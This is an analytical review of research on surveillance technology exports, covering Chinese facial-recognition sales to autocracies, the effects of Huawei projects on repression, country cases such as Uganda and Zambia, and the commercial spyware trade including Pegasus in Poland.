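The evidence that American exports differ from Chinese ones is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The economists found no significant rise in American sales to autocracies and weak democracies in years of unrest, but their estimates were positive, at 0.110 with an error of 0.152 and, after the same adjustments, 0.236 with an error of 0.142. Although the American and Chinese tables may use different scales, the American figures are too imprecise to rule out an effect at least as large as China's. They are equally consistent with autocrats buying from whichever supplier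 is available and with American companies playing no part.

In years of unrest, imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to imports of surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not. This fits governments seeking means of control better than it fits a general increase in Chinese business. The economists also report that elections deteriorated in countries that bought surveillance AI during unrest, though they do not claim that the purchases caused the deterioration.

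The measure of unrest is crude because it counts official investigations, demands, expressions of disapproval and sanctions as well as riots and protests, and it depends on how much the press reports. By this measure, the average mature democracy had more unrest than the average country in the other group. Comparing each country with itself over time reduces the problem, but press coverage can also change from year to year. A contract signed in the same year as a protest may reflect an earlier decision, and an election can bring both demonstrations and a rush of government contracts.

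### Weak points in the data

Companies choose which deals to announce, so the dataset reflects publicity as well as trade. The economists worried mainly that American firms might not announce sales to autocracies, but they argue that firms do announce such deals and cite an American press release about Kuwait. When they removed American exports, China's advantage as a seller barely changed, at 0.494. This check can't test the comparison between Chinese and American customers, which needs the American deals. IPVM's complaint that publicity had inflated Huawei's place in the Carnegie index also applies here.

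Counts of the countries using Chinese surveillance technology vary widely. Greitens (2020), in Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, cites 18 countries from a 2018 Freedom House report, 43 from one by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 52 from the CSIS study, and more than 100 from Huawei's own annual report. These sources measure somewhat different things, and Huawei has an interest in reporting a high number.

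Counting deals is also a poor way to measure volume, because a pilot counts as much as a national network, as it does in the Carnegie index. The economists had contract values for only about 5 per cent of deals, or some 80 contracts. The median was $22.5 million for Chinese sellers and $21.5 million for others. At the Chinese median, China's 238 deals would total about $5.4 billion over 14 years. Hikvision (2026) reported 27.2 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) in overseas revenue from its main business in 2025 alone. Much of that came from ordinary cameras and private customers, but the comparison suggests that a lot of equipment may never appear in a list of announced deals.

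The paper classifies regimes by a cut-off on the Polity scale. In places it describes autocracies and weak democracies as countries scoring below 6, but its tables set the cut-off at 7, so a country scoring exactly 6 is grouped with the autocracies even though Polity's own convention makes it a democracy. The paper counts India as a mature democracy, but V-Dem's classes would put it in the other group. Because the paper groups weak democracies with autocracies, the 0.222 cannot show whether China's tilt is towards dictatorships or towards fragile elected governments, which may behave differently.

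Some of the figures are inconsistent. The averages in the table of purchases imply about 1,320 deals, but the text gives 1,488. The Chinese results in a check that uses only Feldstein's sources match those in the check on deals before 2018 to the third decimal place, which suggests that one table repeats the other by mistake. The two main regressions are also hard to reconcile. The coefficients for all exporters imply that China is 12 percentage points more likely to have a surveillance AI link with a given country than a link in another advanced product (−0.356 + 0.474). The coefficients for China's exports alone imply that a surveillance AI link is 60 points less likely with mature democracies and 38 points less likely with other countries. The paper gives no explanation, though differences between the samples might account for this. The direction of the Chinese results deserves more confidence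 than their size because it recurs in several versions of the test.

### Sales since 2021

The data on deals end in 2021, and no later dataset has the same coverage. Trade statistics are the nearest substitute. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*, by Alessia Noschese and Kai von Carnap, identified the customs codes for surveillance products exported by companies such as Dahua, Hikvision and Huawei. In 2023 China supplied 51 per cent of Africa's imports under those codes and 49 per cent of Southwest Asia and North Africa's. The European Union supplied 22 and 18 per cent respectively, and the United States 3 to 5 per cent.

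Unlike deal counts, these shares measure money, but they include cameras, processors and networking equipment whether or not any AI is involved, and customs offices have no code for face-matching software. The shares also cover only two regions, both with many of the autocracies and weak democracies to which China was already selling, so they can't show whether China's tilt toward such governments has grown.

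Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* reports that all eleven African countries in the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 survey have Chinese suppliers. The eleven include Kenya and Nigeria as well as Egypt, so Chinese companies do well under quite different kinds of government.

The Chinese companies are seeking more business abroad. Hikvision reported in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that overseas sales and newer lines of business had together overtaken its main domestic business for the first time. In 2025 overseas markets provided 29 per cent of its revenue.

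### Why China leads

Demand at home is the best-documented reason. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Kao and the same three colleagues, used Chinese police contracts for facial recognition to show that unrest in a locality led its government to buy more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more products for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. They benefited partly because the contracts gave them data, such as street-camera video, on which to train their algorithms. A foreign start-up would have struggled to get comparable data.

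If this account is right, Beijing's adoption of facial recognition made adoption easier elsewhere by improving the products other governments could buy. The technology would have spread from an autocracy through the market, so buyers would not need to admire China's political system. Mature democracies could benefit from the better products too.

Quality may have come from the same source. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reported that Chinese companies dominated the US government's accuracy rankings for facial recognition. Any lead at the top has since narrowed. France's IDEMIA also claims top-ranked results, and a police force with a small watchlist may not notice the difference between the best products.

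State support is harder to assess. According to China Observers, China spent at least 4.4 per cent of its GDP on supporting its industries in 2023, and loans from its Export-Import Bank often subsidise surveillance projects. State lenders such as the China Development Bank require borrowers to use Chinese suppliers, according to CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa*. Such terms could win a Chinese company a contract regardless of the quality of its cameras. Yet Beraja and colleagues found almost no link between Chinese aid and purchases of Chinese surveillance AI, with a coefficient of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.049. A narrower measure limited to financing gave a coefficient of 0.036 with a standard error of 0.021, which weakly suggests that credit matters. National aid totals would not single out a loan tied to one command centre.

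The dataset is nearly useless for testing low prices as an explanation, though buyers and rivals might be expected to give it first. Similar median contract values do not show that prices were similar, because nobody knows how many cameras each contract bought.

Besides the link to unrest, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies with little AI investment of their own bought more from China, which suggests that some lacked a domestic supplier. Greitens argues in a piece published by Brookings that many officials see the platforms as a remedy for urgent problems such as violent crime, and that the people choosing them are often city or provincial officials with no foreign policy role. A mayor worried about robberies and a president worried about protests may buy the same system from the same company, and in both cases the press release will probably mention only crime.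 To separate these motives, and to learn whether buyers were drawn by cheap credit or a better product, researchers would need the rival bids, loan terms and internal memos behind each contract.

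## What imported surveillance systems do in the buying country

A contract shows that a government has bought surveillance equipment, but not that it will use it against its opponents. Some buyers repressed dissent effectively long before they bought the equipment, and others never get their systems to work properly. To find out whether the equipment increases repression, researchers have to estimate how each buyer would have behaved without it.

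Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, whose Safe City programme is the largest of its kind. The company pitches it directly to national security agencies. Huawei began marketing the programme abroad in 2010, according to Carter and Carter's 2025 article *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. By 2017 the company could name 40 countries that had its smart-city surveillance, and by 2019 it had reportedly installed Safe City systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries. ZTE had similar systems in 160 cities. CSIS's count for Huawei was much lower, so the highest totals may include sales that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

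Governments that buy these systems sometimes advertise them, which can frighten opponents before any cameras are installed. In February 2017, during a violent conflict in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the government announced on the front page of its main newspaper that Huawei would supply 1,500 cameras and nine command centres.

### Repression after Huawei's projects

Carter and Carter took their data from AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary that tracks Chinese development finance. It lists 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. The median transfer was $1.2 million. About 90 per cent of the money went to communications, a category that includes both telephone networks and surveillance equipment. The records rarely show how much of each a government received.

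The study measured repression with four V-Dem scores, none of which concerns street cameras. The scores are expert judgments of how often a government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for what they post.

Carter and Carter used a generalised synthetic control, which estimates how a buyer's scores would have changed without Huawei. A simple comparison of buyers with other countries would mislead, because the buyers were on average poorer and more populous and received more Chinese aid. The internet filtering scores can be laid out in a table with a row for each autocracy and a column for each year. The researchers blank out each buyer's scores from its first sizeable Huawei project onwards, and a program fills the blanks using the buyer's earlier scores, trends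 among autocracies without Huawei projects, and changes in factors such as GDP, protests and coups. If the program's score for one year is 0.8 and the real score is 1.2, the estimated effect for that year is 0.4. The overall result is the average effect over all buyers and all later years.

They did the same separately for democracies, defined as countries scoring at least 0.42 on V-Dem's electoral index. Moving the threshold to 0.33, 0.5 or 0.6, or using Polity instead, made little difference. The table shows the estimates for projects worth at least $1 million. Positive numbers mean more repression, and standard errors are in brackets.

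| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

Carter and Carter estimate that in autocracies these effects equal 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies for filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring, and about 10 per cent for arrests. The range looks slightly high for filtering. Autocracies average 0.94 on that score and democracies −1.28, a gap of 2.22, and the estimated effects are 13 to 22 per cent of it, depending on how large a project has to be to count. The effects took a year or two to appear. Ten years after the first project, the effect on shutdowns had grown to about 35 per cent of the gap.

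In democracies they found no clear or consistent effect. The contrast with autocracies is convincing for filtering and shutdowns, where the estimates differ by about three standard errors. It is much weaker for social media monitoring, the only one of the four outcomes that is itself a form of surveillance. There the estimate for democracies is half that for autocracies, and the difference (0.19) is smaller than its standard error (about 0.21), so Huawei projects may have increased monitoring in democracies too.

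Carter and Carter tested several other explanations, including that experts who notice a large Chinese presence might simply assume that repression has increased. Chinese aid, weapons and official finance had no similar effect on the scores, and neither did the spread of internet access, broadband or fixed telephones. Ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on civil liberties, gave much the same results as V-Dem's.

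A harder problem is that a government may decide to crack down and buy equipment for that purpose in the same year. The program would project the old, milder trend forward, and the whole crackdown would look like an effect of Huawei. Carter and Carter checked that the program could predict scores for hidden years before the purchase. This check would reveal a crackdown already under way, but not one that began with the contract. Such a crackdown is a serious possibility, even though Carter and Carter control for protests, because Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

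Carter and Carter describe their estimates as a lower bound because secret contracts put some of Huawei's customers in the comparison group, which shrinks the measured difference. The comparison group can also include ZTE's customers. But bias from crackdowns enlarges the measured difference, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the estimate.

### Which guardrails mattered

Several elected governments have used Huawei equipment against their critics, so Carter and Carter also asked what protected people in other democracies. They tested whether the effect of Huawei projects varied with V-Dem's scores for different parts of democracy. An active civil society, the rule of law and independent media appeared to help. Where these protections were weak, elected governments were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media than to filter websites or arrest people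 for their posts.

Carter and Carter suggest that monitoring is easier for an elected government because it is less conspicuous than an arrest. It is also harder for courts and journalists to stop, since they have to discover it first. The three guardrails tend to occur together, and Carter and Carter did not try to establish which matters most. They call their results for democracies preliminary. This part of the analysis also uses a different method, because synthetic control cannot handle the comparison.

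### Elections and changes of regime

Beraja and colleagues scored elections on an index that combines whether the opposition could run without harassment, whether the media were biased, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors attended. They compared scores from 2005–07 with scores from more than a decade later in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. The index fell more in countries that had made more surveillance AI deals with China in years of high unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in such deals was associated with a fall of 0.556 (standard error 0.209), nearly as large as the standard deviation of the index among these countries (0.6). With controls for total AI deals, unrest, trade and GDP, the fall was 0.526. Mature democracies showed no consistent decline, with estimates ranging from slightly negative to positive.

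Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a fall of 0.671, but the standard error was 0.360, so this estimate is too noisy to establish much by itself. Still, the estimated declines for American and Chinese equipment are about the same size, which makes it hard to argue that Chinese equipment was especially damaging to elections.

The economists suggest that governments already seeking more control both bought the equipment and made elections worse. They don't claim that the equipment caused the decline. If their suggestion is right, refusing to sell the cameras would not have prevented the decline, though it might have made the crackdown more expensive.

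They also found that 1 of the 21 countries that bought more surveillance AI than the median during high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. If purchases had no connection with democratisation, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. If one of the five transitions had happened among the heavier buyers instead, the counts would be 2 of 21 and 4 of 23.

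Ünver and Ertan (2024), in *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, studied imports of AI and other high technology from China and the United States between 2010 and 2020. They found that Chinese exports were not associated with democratic decline in the importing countries, and that the movement towards autocracy others attribute to Chinese AI also appeared among importers of American AI. They found no significant effect of buying from either country on most indicators of state capacity and technological progress.

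These results don't contradict Carter and Carter's. Carter and Carter concluded that Huawei's effect was distinctive because ordinary growth in internet access did not have the same effect, but they did not compare Huawei with an American or European seller of surveillance equipment. Any supplier's equipment might have had the same effect if the same governments had used it.

### Why the studies disagree about Huawei's customers

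Beraja and colleagues found that China's surveillance AI goes disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Carter and Carter found no such bias in Huawei's transfers. Democracies received about 55 per cent of the money, but a single $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company accounted for much of that. Without Indonesia, nearly 70 per cent went to autocracies, but this tilt disappeared once Carter and Carter took other characteristics into account. Population, low income per head and existing Chinese aid predicted transfers, while regime type, natural resources and recent coup attempts did not.

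One explanation is that the two studies cover different products. An elected government has as much reason as a dictator to want cheap mobile networks, and Huawei's equipment can cost up to 30 per cent less than its competitors'. Facial recognition has a narrower use and may appeal more to governments that fear protest. Carter and Carter draw this contrast themselves.

Differences in method could also explain the disagreement. Carter and Carter control for income per head, while Beraja and colleagues control for total GDP. The choice matters because autocracies tend to be poorer, and Ünver and Ertan found that Chinese exports clustered in poorer countries. Carter and Carter also measure the value of commitments in each year, while Beraja and colleagues record whether a country ever bought anything and compare that with China's sales of other advanced goods.

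A researcher could choose between the explanations by adding income per head to the economists' calculation, or by running Carter and Carter's calculation on Safe City contracts alone. AidData's records are not detailed enough for the second test. For now, the bias in facial recognition sales is plausible, but poverty may explain part of it.

### Uganda

None of these studies measures what police do with imported cameras, so the evidence comes from individual countries. Uganda is the best-documented case of police using them against protesters. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador formally presented President Yoweri Museveni, who had been in power for decades, with a small Safe City platform of 20 cameras at 10 points in Kampala. In 2019 the security forces signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for a facial recognition system. Techpoint Africa reported during the installation that about 2,500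 of a planned 3,200 cameras were in place in the capital. According to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*, a police spokesman said that police were already using facial recognition.

Ugandan police promised that the cameras would cut violent crime. An opposition leader, Ingrid Turinawe, called them "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Other opponents doubted that the police would catch criminals with the cameras, because they considered officers too corrupt and overworked to use the footage.

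In November 2020 the Ugandan authorities arrested two presidential candidates, and protests followed. Police confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them trace some of the more than 836 suspects they arrested, according to a Quartz report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* repeats the story as though the cameras had helped to find all 836. Neither account establishes how many arrests depended on facial recognition and how many on officers watching recordings. Still, the police themselves admitted using the cameras, which is stronger evidence than the usual accusations by opponents.

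In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition politician. According to Carter and Carter, the police had already put spyware on Wine's phone but needed help to operate it, and they shared an office with the engineers. The newspaper's sources were senior security officials, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Wall Street Journal claims Huawei Technologies staff helped Zambia & Uganda*. Huawei and the Ugandan government both denied the report, according to SecurityWeek. If the report is right, the police had the equipment but relied on the supplier's staff for the skill to use it.

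The Ugandan government was already extending its surveillance powers when it acquired Huawei's Safe City cameras. Parliament passed a law allowing the interception of private communications in 2010, years before the first cameras, and passed laws in 2011 and 2022 against some kinds of online speech, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. The cameras gave the government a new way to find people. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026) reports that state surveillance continued to expand significantly in 2025.

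### Zambia

Zambia's case shows how hard it can be to stop a project once a foreign bank has financed it. In January 2013 the Ministry of Home Affairs signed a $210 million contract with ZTE to put cameras on the streets of Lusaka, the capital. According to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*, an anti-corruption group of parliamentarians complained that ZTE had won the contract without competitive bidding and that others had offered lower prices. After a public outcry, the minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled the contract that September and referred the case to the Anti-Corruption Commission.

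Lungu had become president by the time the project returned. In October 2016 the China Development Bank agreed to lend $178.5 million for it, and Citibank's British branch followed with a loan of $78.6 million in 2017. The two loans total $257 million, more than the original price. Construction began in December 2017, but in June 2019 a parliamentary committee found the work still at an early stage.

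A new government took office in Zambia in 2021 and halted other digital projects to avoid a debt crisis, but it kept the US$210m CCTV project. According to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022), Home Affairs Minister Jack Mwiimbu said the project cost too much and that his administration would never have considered it, but that it was 98 per cent complete. The government then opened a national command centre, which serves the police, prisons, immigration department, drug enforcement agency and anti-terrorism centre.

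By then the project had brought radio equipment to 116 districts but street cameras to only four, the Lusaka Times reported. A member of parliament asked why the government was spending so much on cameras when some areas had no police, according to News Diggers. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026) calls the system's use of AI limited. It says the cameras reportedly have facial and licence-plate recognition, and that no specialised independent body oversees them. A bill introduced in 2025 would define the command centre's functions, require licences for cameras and restrict covert ones, according to ZambiaLII's *The Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill No. 1 of 2025* (2025).

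The best-known allegation of political surveillance in Zambia concerns Huawei, not the ZTE cameras. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped the government break into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and that police used the information to track and arrest them. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) records denials from Huawei and both governments. Carter and Carter treat the episode as an example of an elected government misusing Huawei's technology. Public pressure in Zambia stopped the 2013 contract, but the project later returned with a loan attached.

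### Costa Rica and Serbia

Only three countries received more from Huawei than Costa Rica did, according to AidData's records. The share of Costa Rica's people using the internet rose from 36.5 per cent in 2010 to 82.7 per cent in 2021, which Carter and Carter attribute partly to Huawei's projects. Costa Rica is also their main example of guardrails working. Soon after his election in 2018, President Carlos Alvarado Quesada quietly created a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices. Senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

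Here the institutions worked as the theory predicts, but only after the unit had operated for some time. The example is less useful as evidence about imported technology, because the unit collected records that the state already held, and Carter and Carter do not connect it with Huawei's equipment. It does show that Costa Rican prosecutors could investigate a president over personal data, which makes it more likely that they would investigate the misuse of cameras.

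Police in Belgrade, Serbia, chose a Huawei system that was to reach 1,000 cameras in 800 locations. CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse* reports that opponents of President Aleksandar Vučić claim police leaked protest video to pro-government media, which published the images with the names of people in them. Vučić boasted that police could count "each head" at anti-government gatherings. At one rally, protesters climbed a pole and covered a camera lens with duct tape marked "censored". The police deny any abuse, and Huawei said it obeyed Serbian law.

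The claims about leaks remain allegations. If they are true, the abuse did not require facial recognition, because a friendly editor who knows the local activists can name them from an ordinary recording. A ban on face-matching software would not prevent this, so the rules on who may see and release the footage matter at least as much. The president's boast may also discourage people from attending protests, regardless of what the software can do.

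### Underused systems and the evidence on crime

Governments often get less from these systems than their sellers or critics expect. Carter and Carter cite a 2021 book by Feldstein, who found that several governments had imported tools of digital repression and then struggled to use them. They suggest this is why Huawei often sends staff with the equipment. Researchers have found Huawei devices capable of deep packet inspection in the networks of 72 countries, and have documented their use for censorship in at least 18. Some of the others may censor without anyone noticing, but the presence of such a device is still weak evidence that a government uses it to censor.

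Weak administration limits how much surveillance systems can improve public safety, and also how far they can be used for repression. A command centre helps against robbery only if operators notice the incident, officers can reach the place and prosecutors can use the recording. Zambia had about 25,000 police officers for nearly 18 million people when its centre opened. The government presented the cameras as a way to make up for that shortage, but officers still have to respond to what the cameras show. Repression can take fewer staff, since a few officers searching recordings for known activists may be enough to frighten many others.

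The Institute of Development Studies' 2026 survey of eleven African countries, including Uganda and Zambia, found no compelling evidence that smart-city surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime, Global Issues reported. The researchers also found such systems in Zambia and Senegal, which in their view have no terrorist threat or serious crime problem. In Mozambique, they found cameras placed in areas where the political opposition was concentrated. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with one of the survey's editors, likewise reports that there is no independent evidence that the systems work.

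That does not prove the cameras have no effect on crime. Critics of mass surveillance wrote the survey, and the governments concerned have published little that would let anyone test their claims. Contracts can also require secrecy. Huawei's agreement in Mauritius, where the government has spent $456 million on such technology, required the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions.

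An arrest that cameras made possible shows that they can help solve a crime, but not that they reduce crime or that spending the same money on officers would have achieved less. A useful evaluation would compare the change in crime after installation with the change in similar places without cameras, and would allow for the possibility that cameras bring more offences to police attention. Zambia could attempt one, because it installed cameras in only four districts. Those districts include its largest cities, so an evaluator would have to compare trends rather than levels of crime. Mwiimbu's ministry promised an evaluation once the system was running.

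## How spyware made in democracies reached autocracies

Chinese companies are the best-known sellers of camera systems to autocracies, but much of the spyware that autocracies buy comes from democracies. Israeli, Italian and German companies built the leading products and sold them to democracies and autocracies alike. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Kot (2023) counted 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-searching equipment since 2011, 56 of them from firms based in Israel or connected to it.

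The spyware trade is therefore a good place to look for democracies' influence on autocracies. Investigators also know a surprising amount about it, because hackers have leaked one company's internal files, laboratories have examined victims' phones, and Polish prosecutors have spent more than two years investigating a single government's purchase.

### From a software flaw to a government client

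A researcher who finds an unfixed flaw in a phone's software can report it, sell it directly or sell it through a broker. Brokers buy a flaw, or the code that exploits it, and sell it to a government, another client or another broker, so one flaw can be resold several times, according to *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Operation Zero is a Russian broker of this kind.

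A broker usually sells a single component. A vendor such as NSO Group combines several components into a working product, because a phone has more than one layer of protection. The vendor then supplies updates, training and technical help for as long as the customer pays. Resellers sell a vendor's product to new customers, sometimes under another name, and add training or adapt it to local conditions. Some resellers belong to the vendor and others work on contract.

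This description comes largely from interviews with anonymous insiders, some of whom are intermediaries. They can explain how the trade works, but nobody knows what share of sales goes through intermediaries.

The Italian company RCS Lab was an early reseller. From as early as 2012, it helped another Italian company, Hacking Team, sell its Remote Control System spyware to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan, which is one of the world's most closed dictatorships. Outsiders learned of RCS Lab's role only because hackers published Hacking Team's files in 2015. RCS Lab later became a rival vendor, selling its own spyware, called Hermit.

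Using a reseller probably gave Hacking Team contacts and some cover, but it did not move these sales to a country with laxer rules, since both firms were Italian. The earliest sales may not have needed a special licence, because the main international agreement on export controls did not cover intrusion software until December 2013.

*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identifies ten companies in Mexico that resold or brokered NSO's Pegasus spyware to government buyers. The evidence includes documents that later Mexican administrations released. The resellers appear to have written misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name, so an auditor who read one would not have known that the state was buying Pegasus.

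Vendors can also choose where to export from. Each EU member state issues its own export licences, and some enforce the rules less strictly than others. According to Feldstein and Kot, NSO created subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus to help sell its products, and Intellexa, the group behind Predator, set up in Cyprus, Greece and Malta. Roberts and colleagues call countries with permissive rules "stepping stone" jurisdictions, because companies there can pass goods on to a third country.

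Hidden resellers also make it harder to tell whether one government influenced a neighbour's purchase or the same reseller approached both, because a list of purchases may not show the reseller's involvement.

Governments that cannot afford the leading products have cheaper options. Feldstein and Kot describe a second tier of small firms, many in countries such as India, the Philippines and Cyprus, and some European companies that repackaged publicly available code. A hacking group based in Pakistan lightly modified a free program instead of using a supplier. Such tools are less capable than Pegasus, but they leave no contract behind, so this part of the spread is probably the least visible.

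### Owners and investors

The Atlantic Council's researchers have tried to map everyone on the selling side, including vendors, suppliers, holding companies, investors and key individuals. Their 2025 edition covers 561 entities in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, up from 435 in 42 countries a year earlier. Only 43 of the 130 additions were new in 2024. The rest were older entities that the researchers had missed, so most of the increase is not market growth. The count of resellers is especially uncertain, and the report's figures conflict, with seven added worldwide but ten in Mexico alone.

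The number of US investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, putting the United States ahead of Israel. AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon in late 2024, and Integrity Partners invested in the Israeli vendor Candiru in early 2025, although Candiru had been on a US government blacklist since 2021.

These figures count investors, not dollars, so they don't show how much of the industry's money is American. They do show that private investors in a democracy finance companies whose products autocracies use. They don't show whether democracies buy from those companies, because the map would look the same if an American fund backed a vendor with no democratic customers.

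Gaps in public records also limit the map. Company registries in Britain and Czechia show a firm's full history, including changes of name and owner, but those in Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and the British Virgin Islands provide little or no information. The known entities cluster in Israel, India and Italy, so the researchers can learn little from registries in two of those three countries.

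### Which governments buy

Feldstein and Kot's inventory is still the best count of buyers. It lists 74 governments, of which 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. V-Dem classed 89 countries as autocracies and 90 as democracies in 2022, so the inventory includes about half of the world's autocracies and a third of its democracies. That gap is smaller than Feldstein and Kot suggest when they conclude that autocracies are much likelier to buy.

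The inventory covers digital forensics as well as spyware. Digital forensics here means equipment for extracting data from phones, and the Israeli firm Cellebrite is a leading supplier. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought such equipment, so a democracy can be on the list without having bought spyware like Pegasus. Because the inventory records events separately, a researcher could recount without the forensics entries, and the share of autocracies might well rise.

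Other biases work in the opposite direction. *Global Inventory of Commercial Spyware & Digital Forensics* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) draws on news reports and on organisations such as Citizen Lab, Privacy International and Freedom House, which mostly look for abuse. If a police force uses spyware only against drug traffickers, no journalist will send a phone to a laboratory and nobody will learn of the contract. The inventory also leaves out governments that develop their own tools. America's National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200 are among the most capable hackers in the world and have little need of a vendor, so some of the democracies that rely most on hacking phones may not count as buyers.

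These omissions help explain why the inventory differs so much from Beraja and colleagues' data on surveillance AI, in which mature democracies bought more per country than other states. Companies advertise smart-city contracts but conceal spyware contracts, so the two records have different gaps.

The evidence on individual vendors is thinner. *The Global Spyware Market Index*, published by Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, lists 33 suspected government customers of the German vendor FinFisher and classes only two as full democracies. The source is weak and the "full democracy" category excludes flawed democracies, but the count suggests that most of FinFisher's customers were not among the most secure democracies.

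Feldstein and Kot's inventory, last updated in March 2023, lists nine more governments than the 65 in Feldstein's 2020 version. Part of that increase reflects closer scrutiny of the industry and the decision to include forensics. The Atlantic Council's work maps sellers and leaves customers for further study, so it does not replace the inventory.

### Pegasus and the Israeli government

Israel treats spyware as a defence export, so NSO needs the government's permission to sell Pegasus abroad. Smalley (2026) reports in *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, that this in effect gives Israel a veto over NSO's customers. Israeli officials have also used access to Pegasus in diplomacy. After NSO paused its contract with Saudi Arabia over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Israeli officials pressed it to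 resume.

Jamal Khashoggi was killed in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. Feldstein and Kot report that investigators later found Pegasus on the phones of people close to him, and that Saudi operatives probably used what they learned to plan the murder. If the account of Israeli pressure is right, an elected government pushed a private company to keep supplying an absolute monarchy after a notorious abuse. The influence came through a licence and a foreign policy that favoured the sale, and did not require Saudi Arabia to admire or imitate Israel. There is no public record of licensing decisions that would show how often Israel encouraged a sale and how often it merely allowed one.

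Much of what outsiders know about who uses Pegasus comes from forensic work on phones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's technical staff look for traces that match those on other infected devices. The traces can show which product was on a phone and when, but they seldom identify the customer. Investigators usually infer the customer from who was targeted, so an infected phone belonging to a Polish opposition lawyer would lead them to suspect the Polish government.

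The widest view came from the Pegasus Project of 2021, in which sixteen media outlets worked from a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories, a journalists' organisation, and Amnesty had obtained the list, which they understood to contain the numbers of people selected by NSO's clients. Reporters identified more than 1,000 of these people in over 50 countries, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. A number's presence on the list suggests that a customer was interested in its owner, but only an examination of the phone can show that an attack succeeded.

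Investigators have documented Pegasus attacks on civil society in countries ranging from Spain, a liberal democracy, through Thailand and Hungary to Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Poland is the most thoroughly investigated buyer.

### Poland

Poland bought Pegasus in 2017, under a government led by the national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS). The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, a police agency, ran it. Part of the money came from the Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime. Radio Lublin (2024) reported that in August 2024 prosecutors charged Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, over the transfer of 25 million zloty (about $7 million) from the fund for the purchase, and that he in effect denied the offence.

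Prosecutors say that the authorities used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The 25 million zloty alone comes to about 43,000 zloty ($12,000) per person. This is a minimum, since there may have been other payments. It suggests that Pegasus is far too expensive for mass surveillance but cheap enough for a government to use on hundreds of people.

Poland's Pegasus targets included the head of the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). Another target was Roman Giertych, a lawyer for the opposition leader, Donald Tusk. Citizen Lab found at least 18 instances of Pegasus running on Giertych's phone between September and December 2019, and the Polish media later published recordings of his conversations with Tusk from that year. Tusk, who became prime minister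 in December 2023, says the previous government also monitored his wife and daughter.

PiS maintains that the agencies needed Pegasus to fight crime and protect national security, and that they used it with court approval on people they had good reason to suspect. Early findings supported the claim about court approval. In a written answer to a member of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the justice ministry said that prosecutors had so far found prior court consent for every operation. But by June 2026 prosecutors had charged three anti-corruption officers over the surveillance of a lawyer without court consent, which the officers allegedly concealed with false paperwork, according to *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach* (Zielińska, 2026). The officers deny guilt. If the allegation is true, the case shows a weakness in court approval as a safeguard,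 because judges can only review the requests that officers submit.

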